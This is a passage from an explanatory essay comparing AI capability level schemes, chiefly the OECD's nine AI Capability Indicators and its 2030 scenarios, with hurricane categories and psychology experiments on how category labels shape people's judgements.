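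The problem-solving scale can miss progress on harder problems, because it ranks problems more by how much interpretation they need than by how hard they are. Level 2 covers problems stated in a field's conventional terms, and Level 3 covers problems described in everyday language. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Olympiad problems are stated in conventional mathematical terms, so a system could go from school algebra to a gold medal without reaching Level 3. That may be a sensible choice for a labour ministry, since workers often have to turn a messy situation into a well-defined problem, but the scale would be a poor guide for a ministry that funds mathematics.

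Ratings also go out of date. The OECD published them about 200 days after the experts finalised them. In that time, AI time horizons would have doubled on METR's trend since 2019, or grown nearly fivefold on its trend since 2024. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, lists a paper from May 26, 2026 but no revised ratings. By that date, time horizons would have grown about 7-fold or 75-fold on the same two trends since the experts finalised the ratings. Time horizons mostly measure software work, so the ratings for robot arms may have aged much better, but officials can't tell because all nine ratings have the same date.

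The delay matters most for problem solving, where the experts judged the preview of o1 too brittle for Level 3. They left o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition. The full release of o1 came a month after the ratings closed, and the ECI rose 25 points between then and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Scenarios to 2030

The OECD has used the indicators to describe possible futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios and rates each on all nine scales. It also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI would complete with a 50% success rate by mid-2030. The ratings below follow the order of the first table.

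| Scenario | Nine ratings in 2030 | Software tasks | Simulated robotics tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress slows | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Progress continues | 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 24 days | 2 days |
| Progress accelerates | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | Over a month | Over a month |

Between the first two scenarios, simulated robotics tasks become 20 times longer while both robot ratings stay at 2. Hobbs and colleagues expect skills learned in simulation to transfer badly to the real world, so keeping the ratings unchanged may be correct. Still, the OECD found whole levels too coarse. In the "slows" scenario, it marks the change on five of the nine scales as "<1", meaning AI improves without reaching the next level.

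The scenarios have no assigned probabilities because the experts consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The performance those experts described for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios. These two scenarios have the same rating on the language scale, although the software tasks in one are 12 times longer than in the other.

Readers can check the time estimates against later results, but they can't yet do this with the ratings. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI completes four-hour software tasks in 2030. In January 2026, a month before the paper came out, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. Its later correction of up to 20 percent would still leave the model above four hours. METR's task suite had changed and its estimates are uncertain, so this is a reason to doubt the scenario but doesn't rule it out. The ratings start from late 2024, although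 Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and label the changes as "from 2025", and nobody has published new ratings to compare with them.

### Whether officials understand or use the levels

The OECD says that the indicators let policymakers track AI progress and check the claims of technology leaders independently. Showing that they work would require an example of the indicators improving an official's understanding or changing a decision, and none seems to have been published.

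The available evidence shows that the indicators have spread. Delegations from Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and six other countries commented on the scenarios paper, and the OECD says the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. An EU website on digital skills also described the indicators. One of its summaries, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), lists ten scales, including consciousness. The OECD's technical report contains a draft consciousness scale, but the OECD left it out of the nine scales it published.

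The British government commented on the OECD's scenarios but doesn't obviously use the levels in its own. In the slowest trajectory in its *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Readers can understand a share of tasks without having the levels explained, although somebody still has to decide which tasks to count.

The OECD's other main use of the indicators is in *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), which compares the ratings with the abilities that occupations need. A smaller gap means an occupation is more exposed. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives an average gap of 2.0 for production jobs, 5.8 for legal jobs and 6.4 for community and social services. Calculating a total like this involves arithmetic on levels, which requires an assumption about how a step in manipulation compares with a step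 in language, and the level descriptions don't supply one.

For the OECD's indicators, there is at least some evidence of how readers respond. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reported that the OECD stressed the measure doesn't predict job losses. But InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) said the analysis had identified the workers facing "the most immediate displacement risk" and gave the timing for many clerical workers as "now". This evidence comes from journalists, who have their own reasons to be dramatic, so officials may interpret the measure more accurately.

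Even with clear capability levels, officials who compare measures of workers' exposure to AI will find that the measures disagree. The International Labour Organization warned in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that exposure indices vary widely with their method, and that recent ones based on AI capabilities point to analytical and managerial jobs as exposed. The OECD's index, published three months later, puts clerical work near the top but ranks production and food preparation as much more exposed than law.

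The OECD could run an inexpensive test of its indicators. It could give some officials the nine ratings with their descriptions, give others the benchmark scores, and ask both groups which of 20 real tasks current systems can do reliably. It could then run the tasks on those systems to see which group was more accurate. It could also check whether outside experts, working only from the published descriptions, gave the same ratings.

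### Levels drawn around the present

Much of the published criticism of the scales comes from the OECD itself. All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved at the upper ones, so a rating near the middle was almost guaranteed. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability, and a 3 for vision can't be compared with a 3 for language.

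Updating the levels could make this worse. If the experts redraw them around whatever AI can do in 2027, the ratings will stay near the middle however much AI improves. The OECD argues that a framework based on human abilities will remain stable until AI surpasses people, because those abilities change little. This reasoning holds for Level 5, but Levels 2 to 4 follow the history of AI research. For anyone to see progress across those levels, the OECD would have to keep their wording fixed or re-rate older systems whenever it changed.

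The OECD admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and it plans to clarify this. At Level 5 for creativity, for instance, AI might write a critically acclaimed international bestselling memoir, which hardly any human could do. The OECD also suggests Level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. By that standard, an AI system could match an ordinary person at everything and still not count as AGI. The OECD criticises DeepMind's Superhuman level, which requires a system to outperform everyone, as abstract and hard to measure, but there is no test for the OECD's own memoir example either.

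The scales are also inconsistent about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false information as fact. The knowledge scale places a solution at Level 5, while the metacognition scale places the critical evaluation of knowledge at Level 3. The OECD says its experts disagree about how hard the problem is, and that a later version may need to reconcile their views. It accepts that many researchers may dispute its ratings and has invited them to submit evidence to an online repository. It also planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026 and work on new tests in 2027. These are reasonable answers, but the results have not yet appeared.

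### Nine scales or one overall level

Despite these faults, nine scales show uneven abilities far better than one level does. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant of each scenario in which abilities develop unevenly. In "Simple Robots", AI rates 4 for language and 3 for everything else. In "Digital-Only AI", it rates 4 on five scales but remains at 2 for manipulation and robotic intelligence.

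| Profile | Lowest rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI in November 2024 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Simple Robots | 3 | 3.1 |
| Digital-Only AI | 2 | 3.3 |

If the overall level is the lowest of the nine ratings, Digital-Only AI ranks below Simple Robots and level with the AI of 2024, although it could do professional work on a computer that takes a person weeks. If the overall level is the average, Digital-Only AI ranks highest. Governments worried about office jobs or short of care workers would want to know which of these two kinds of AI they faced, and the nine separate ratings show that while a single overall level does not. DeepMind's ten-faculty profile would also distinguish the two by their cognitive abilities, but it has no scale for handling objects.

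Rating each capability on a separate scale still hides unevenness within that capability. GPT-4o and AIBO both rate 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o remembers conversations well but has no body and little ability to read social cues. AIBO has a body and basic perception but can solve only simple social problems. The rating alone would give a care home no reason to prefer either, and it would have to read the seven underlying dimensions to learn how they differ.

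## Hurricane categories and experiments on how people read categories

No AI level scheme has been in public use long enough to show how readers respond to it, but hurricane categories have. The engineer Herb Saffir and the meteorologist Bob Simpson developed their scale in the early 1970s, and Americans on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts have heard storms described by category ever since. Researchers have asked these people what they think the categories mean and tested whether changing the categories changes their decisions. Psychologists have also studied how labels affect judgements of simpler things, such as the length of a line.

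A hurricane's category depends only on its maximum sustained wind, the highest one-minute average wind speed at a height of 10 metres. The wind speeds and descriptions below come from the National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021). The last column comes from a study of American hurricanes between 1900 and 2005 that the psychologist Alan Stewart cites in *Perceptions of Hurricane Destructiveness and Self-Reported Likelihood of Evacuation* (2008).

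| Category | Sustained wind | Official description of damage | Average damage compared with Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 mph | Some | 1 |
| 2 | 96–110 mph | Extensive | 7 times |
| 3 | 111–129 mph | Devastating | 18 times |
| 4 | 130–156 mph | Catastrophic | 98 times |
| 5 | 157 mph or more | Catastrophic | 144 times |

(The Center's document starts Category 5 at 156 mph, the same speed at which Category 4 ends. Other listings give 157.)

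Damage rises by a factor of about 3.5 per category on these figures, which the Center rounds to four, although the category numbers are evenly spaced. The steps also vary a lot. Damage increases sevenfold from Category 1 to Category 2 but only by half from Category 4 to Category 5, where the official description doesn't change.

### Similar damage, four categories apart

Two hurricanes hit the United States within a month of each other in 2018. Stacy Stewart and Robbie Berg (2019), in *Hurricane Florence*, give the official figures for one, and NOAA's *Hurricane Michael upgraded to a Category 5 at time of U.S. landfall* gives them for the other. (NOAA is the government agency that includes the Hurricane Center.)

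| | Florence | Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Category at landfall | 1 | 5 |
| Sustained wind at landfall | About 90 mph | 160 mph |
| Direct deaths in the US | 22 | 16 |
| Damage in the US | About $24 billion | About $25 billion |

Water caused most of Florence's damage. The storm moved so slowly that nearly 36 inches of rain fell at one place in North Carolina, far above the state's previous record of about 24 inches for a tropical storm. Flooding reached more than 74,000 buildings in the state. Of the storm's 22 direct deaths, 17 were caused by freshwater floods, four by wind and one by a tornado.

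The category also gives little idea of storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Hurricane Ike landed in Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 with a surge of about 20 feet, while Hurricane Charley landed in Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 with a surge of about 7 feet. Surge depends partly on a storm's size, speed and angle of approach, and on the shape of the seabed. Ike's hurricane-force winds extended up to 125 miles from its centre, and Charley's no more than 25. The scale used to give a range of surge heights for each category, but the Center removed the ranges in 2010 because storms like these fell far outside them.

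The categories became more accurate about wind as a result, but wind accounts for only 8 percent of US hurricane deaths, compared with 49 percent for storm surge and 27 percent for rain, according to *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025).

Hurricane Michael shows how small the difference between two categories can be. During the storm, forecasters estimated its winds at 155 mph, which made it a Category 4. After months of analysis, they raised the estimate to 160 mph, which made it a Category 5. NOAA wrote that the revision was well within the normal range of uncertainty and "of little practical significance", yet it made Michael the first hurricane to hit the United States as a Category 5 since 1992.

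The energy a hurricane releases rises with roughly the cube of its wind speed, so the 5 mph revision raised the estimate of that energy by about 10 percent. A storm that strengthens from 130 to 156 mph releases about 73 percent more energy but remains a Category 4. Michael's change of category is a real example of what happened to the invented system that rose from 49 to 51, and the agency that assigns the categories has said that nothing important happened at the cut-off.

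### What coastal residents think the numbers mean

*US Gulf Coast residents underestimate hurricane destructive potential* (2010) summarises three studies Alan Stewart ran on how people interpret hurricane categories. In one, 349 students estimated the damage from a hurricane of each category, and 75 percent gave estimates that rose by the same amount from each category to the next. In another, he put similar questions to 402 randomly chosen coastal residents while a hurricane was threatening. He reported in 2008 that half of them answered this way and in 2010 that 63 percent did, but he doesn't explain the difference.

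The University of Georgia's *Weathering the storm* reports that coastal residents underestimated the damage by a factor of about 2 for a Category 2 hurricane and about 15 for a Category 5. Given the damage multiples in the first table, this means they expected a Category 5 to do roughly 10 times as much damage as a Category 1, when the average is 144 times.

For the third study, Stewart's team phoned 396 people in 49 Gulf Coast counties in September 2008, when several storms were active. About 94 percent said they had at least some understanding of hurricane categories, but most did not know how destructive each one was. The team asked people how likely they would be to leave if a hurricane was forecast to strike their community and officials recommended leaving. It randomly chose whether to describe the storm by its category or by its potential damage. For example, some people heard that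 the storm was a Category 3, while others heard that it could do 18 times as much damage as when it first became a hurricane. People who heard the damage multiples were more likely to say they would leave, especially for storms of Categories 2 and 3.

This is good evidence that a number with an obvious meaning can influence people more than a category. But it doesn't show how people respond to a category and a number together, because the question with the damage multiples didn't mention the category. That question also implied that the storm was growing, which might be alarming in itself. Only 36 percent of the people contacted took part, and they said what they would do, which may differ from what they later did. Ike arrived four days after the last interview, as a Category 2 storm with a 20-foot surge.

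People also use the categories as thresholds for action. Mol and colleagues describe a survey after Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm that brought around 30 inches of rain in 2020. Several people said they usually leave only for a Category 3 or higher, and many said the rain had surprised them. Forecasters call any storm of Category 3 or above a "major" hurricane, which may encourage this rule. The rule works for wind damage, but someone who follows it will stay home for a storm like Florence.

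Earlier categories can also affect how people read later ones. In the two experiments in *Weather Warning Uncertainty*, participants watched a sequence of warnings about an approaching storm. Those who saw a Category 5 warning at any point tended to overestimate the threat, even if later warnings showed that the storm had weakened. The size of the effect depended on what participants had to judge. Critics of AI levels fear this kind of anchoring on a named level, though wind speeds without categories might have anchored people too.

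The participants' mistake could be a sensible habit in real life. Hurricane Florence was a Category 4 three days before it made landfall as a Category 1. A North Carolina resident who ignored the downgrade and left would have made a better decision than one who trusted it.

### A sixth category or a broader scale

Category 5 has no upper limit, so a storm with 200 mph winds gets the same label as one with 157 mph winds, although the stronger storm releases about twice the energy. In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale* (2024), James Kossin and Michael Wehner argue that this matters more as the climate warms and the strongest storms get stronger. They introduce a hypothetical Category 6, which would start above 192 mph (309 km/h), according to Contant (2024).

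Kossin said in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *In a warming world, climate scientists consider category 6 hurricanes* (2024) that they wanted to make people aware that the risk from storms now in Category 5 had grown, and were not proposing to change the scale. The Associated Press (2024) asked three other specialists, including Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and none saw a need for a sixth category. One argument against it was that Category 5 already means catastrophic damage.

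Both sides have a point, because they want the categories for different purposes. A family deciding whether to leave would do the same thing for a Category 5 as for a Category 6, so the extra level wouldn't help them. A scientist who wants the public to see that hurricanes are getting stronger needs a scale on which the strongest storms can still move up. AI level schemes often have to serve both purposes. A wide top level can work for triggering precautions, but it would be a bad way to show progress.

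A different proposal, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, covers the missing hazards by rating wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, using the existing categories for wind. The overall category is at least the highest of the three ratings. It goes up by one if two hazards share a rating of 3 or more, and it reaches 6 if two hazards are rated 5, or if one is rated 5 and the other two 4. Mol and colleagues tested the scale on ten imaginary storms, four of which appear below with each hazard's rating in brackets.

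| Storm resembling | Wind | Surge | Rain | Current category | Broader scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 85 mph (1) | 10 feet (4) | 31 inches (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Katrina | 120 mph (3) | 20 feet (5) | 12 inches (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Sally | 120 mph (3) | 4 feet (1) | 31 inches (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Fran | 120 mph (3) | 8 feet (2) | 8 inches (1) | 3 | 3 |

The broader scale rates the Florence-like storm as extremely dangerous, which the current category does not. But it gives the second and third storms the same overall category, although one is most dangerous to people on the beach and the other to people near inland rivers. The National Hurricane Center (2012) rejected combined scales, arguing that they "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them" and that each hazard calls for a different response. It preferred to warn about each hazard directly, and was testing a separate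 storm surge warning and a map of expected flooding.

Under the new scale, forecasters would publish the three ratings alongside the overall category, which partly answers this objection. Mol and colleagues cite Paxton, Collins and Myers' *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale* (2024) as finding that focus groups liked the separate ratings. The choice between the OECD's nine ratings and a single level for AI is similar. A combined level can prevent the worst underestimates, but people need the separate ratings to know what to prepare for.

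In October and November 2024, Mol and colleagues tested the scale on 4,000 people in US coastal states. Everyone saw warnings about all ten storms, with the same figures for wind, surge and rain. Half saw the current category, and half saw the new overall category with a rating for each hazard.

| Measure | Current scale | Broader scale |
|---|---|---|
| Storms whose main hazard people identified, out of 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
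| Intention to leave, from 1 to 5, when the broader scale was at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to leave when both scales gave the same category | 3.1 | 2.7 |

People understood the storms better with the new scale, though still badly. Scores were low partly because the researchers accepted only one main hazard as correct, even when two had the same rating. More flexible marking doubled the average score. The new scale had only a small effect on people's intentions to leave. For storms that the current scale underrates, the new scale raised the average intention by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because many people who read "31 inches of rain" already planned to leave.

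In June 2026 the broader scale was still a proposal, according to WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026).

### Why forecasters keep the categories

The Hurricane Center has explained the weaknesses of its scale in detail and still calls it "an excellent tool for alerting the public". Mol and colleagues want to replace the scale but acknowledge that forecasters need only one quantity to apply it, that the public has known it for decades, and that its categories were chosen to reflect potential damage. They kept numbered categories in their own scale to make it familiar. Stewart supports the current scale and would add public education about how steeply damage rises.

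None of these critics wants forecasters to publish wind speeds alone. They disagree about what the categories should measure and what to publish with them, a much narrower dispute than the one about AI levels. People who have used the categories for fifty years may defend them partly because a change would be confusing. AI levels aren't yet familiar enough to the public for that defense to apply.

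The forecasters' case also depends on the categories being used for evacuation decisions. Residents have a few days to decide whether to leave, and a label that makes a dangerous storm easy to recognise is useful even if it leaves out most of the detail. Someone asking how fast AI is improving has no such deadline and may want the detail that capability levels leave out.

### Lines, job applicants and star ratings

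Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a label, which is hard to do in hurricane studies because people know other things about storms. In *Classification and Quantitative Judgement* (1963), Henri Tajfel and A. L. Wilkes asked about 60 people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, which ranged from about 16 to 23 centimetres. Each line was about 5 percent longer than the one before. Some people saw the letter A with the four shorter lines and B with the four longer ones. Others saw letters assigned at random, or no letters.

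The longest A line was a little under a centimetre shorter than the shortest B line. People who saw the consistent labels judged this gap to be clearly larger than the other groups did. There was weaker evidence that the labels also made lines with the same letter look more alike. This suggests that AI capability levels may exaggerate a small gain across a cut-off more reliably than they make a large gain within a level look smaller.

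Olivier Corneille and colleagues (2002) repeated the experiment in *On the Role of Familiarity With Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation*, asking participants in Belgium and the United States to estimate the lines' lengths in centimetres or inches. The labels distorted estimates more when participants had to use the unit they weren't used to. So the original effect replicated, but its size depends on how well people can judge the quantity without the label. There doesn't seem to be a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data.

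Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement (1994) found a similar effect with temperature. They asked people to estimate average temperatures on particular dates, and the estimated difference between two dates was larger when they fell in different months. Actual average temperatures change gradually through the year, with no jump at the start of a month.

People might reasonably assume that a boundary exists for a reason, so Myron Rothbart and colleagues studied plainly arbitrary ones in *Effects of Arbitrarily Placed Category Boundaries on Similarity Judgments* (1997). They asked people to compare items on a numerical scale, such as job applicants with different scores. People judged two applicants more alike when both were in the same category than when a boundary separated them, although the difference in scores was the same. This comparison can't show whether the boundary makes items seem more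 different or the shared label makes them seem more alike.

In *Abandoning a Label Doesn't Make It Disappear* (2013), Francesco Foroni and Rothbart had people compare drawings of bodies that ranged from thin to heavy, with labels on parts of the range. The labels still influenced people's judgements after the researchers removed them. If the same is true of AI levels, OpenAI's quiet retreat from its five levels won't immediately change how people who learned them think about progress.

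People also sort results into categories of their own, which removing labels can't prevent. In *The Binary Bias*, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2018) showed people sets of results that varied in both direction and strength, such as scientific findings that something slightly or greatly improves or harms health. People tended to sort the results into favourable and unfavourable ones and compare the number on each side, giving too little weight to the strength of each result. If three studies each find a benefit of 1 point and a fourth finds a harm of 6 points, the average is a harm of 0.75 points, but someone who only counts studies will see three in favour and one against.

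Fisher, George Newman and Ravi Dhar found the same habit in people reading customer reviews, who treated four stars much like five and one star much like two.

These readers created a two-level scheme without being given one. Publishing only continuous measures of AI capability might therefore replace a written, official cut-off with private ones that differ from reader to reader. For example, someone who sees a chart of benchmark results may count how many are above the human average. This somewhat weakens the case against levels, although a published level could also add its own distortion to the one readers already introduce.

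### Putting a number beside the label

A natural compromise is to print a level and a number together. The best-known tests of this concern the fixed terms for probability in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). These terms are levels on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent.

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the likelihood terms conveyed. The answers were closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, even when the volunteers could consult its definitions. The answers matched the definitions better when the sentence itself included the numerical range. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

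Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested with 924 participants where to put the numerical ranges that define the US intelligence services' probability words. Without the ranges, 32 percent of interpretations matched the official meaning, compared with 66 percent when the range appeared in brackets after the word. A link to the full table, or a note that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, didn't help much. The OECD's indicators and DeepMind's levels mostly rely on readers to look up the definitions, which these results suggest few will do.

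These experiments show that a range helps people agree on what a level means, which is the main benefit defenders claim for levels. They don't show that a range helps people see gradual change. A forecast that rises from 91 to 99 percent is still "very likely (90–100%)", and a system that improves from 51 to 68 would still be "Advanced (50–100)". Readers need the score itself to see the improvement.

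Even then, the label will probably affect how people read the score. In Mol and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the exact wind, surge and rainfall figures, and one group also saw a category rating for each hazard. For the two storms with the same overall category on both scales, that group was less inclined to leave. Mol and colleagues suggest that 8 feet of surge sounds alarming until a reader learns that it is only a Category 2 surge. The ratings may have corrected an overestimate of the danger, or they may have falsely reassured people, since one of the two storms was a Category 3, the point at which many people decide to leave. We can't tell which, because the experiment had no right answer to compare with people's choices.

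So a reader who sees "Advanced (68)" has the same score to go on as a reader who sees only "68", but may draw a different conclusion from it. This can be useful, because most people don't know whether an AI score of 68 is impressive and could learn that from a good label. But the label has to be well chosen, because showing the score beside it won't fully prevent a bad label from misleading readers.

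### How far the comparison goes

When the Hurricane Center raised its estimate of Michael's wind speed, people could see that the change was 5 mph and judge how much it mattered. General AI capability has no agreed unit like mph, only rival measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. Printing a number beside an AI level therefore means choosing a measure, and that choice can be as contentious as the level itself.

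Labels probably affect people's judgements more when the unit is unfamiliar. Corneille's participants relied on labels more when they estimated in an unfamiliar unit, and hardly anyone has an intuitive sense of 167 points on the ECI. If the result carries over, AI levels will distort people's judgements more than hurricane categories do, and people will also need them more. This is a guess based on how people judged the lengths of lines, but researchers could test it by giving people levels alongside either familiar or unfamiliar measures of the same systems.

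Researchers could also estimate the damage from each hurricane category because they had records of more than a century of storms. But people need to know what AI will do at each new level when it has only just reached that level, so nobody can attach a tested figure like "18 times the damage" to an Expert AGI.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote capability schemes that apply to their own products, so they have a stake in the ratings that NOAA doesn't have in hurricane categories. Hurricane Michael's upgrade raised no suspicion that NOAA wanted the storm to rank higher. If an AI company announced a similar small revision, from just below a cut-off to just above it, the company would find it harder to persuade people that it had no motive.

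Like hurricane categories, capability levels can omit hazards. Wind speed is a poor guide to flooding, and an overall capability level may be a poor guide to whether a model can break into computer systems. The National Hurricane Center therefore warns about storm surge separately. Similarly, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of a level specific to cybersecurity, without having to decide how close the model was to AGI.
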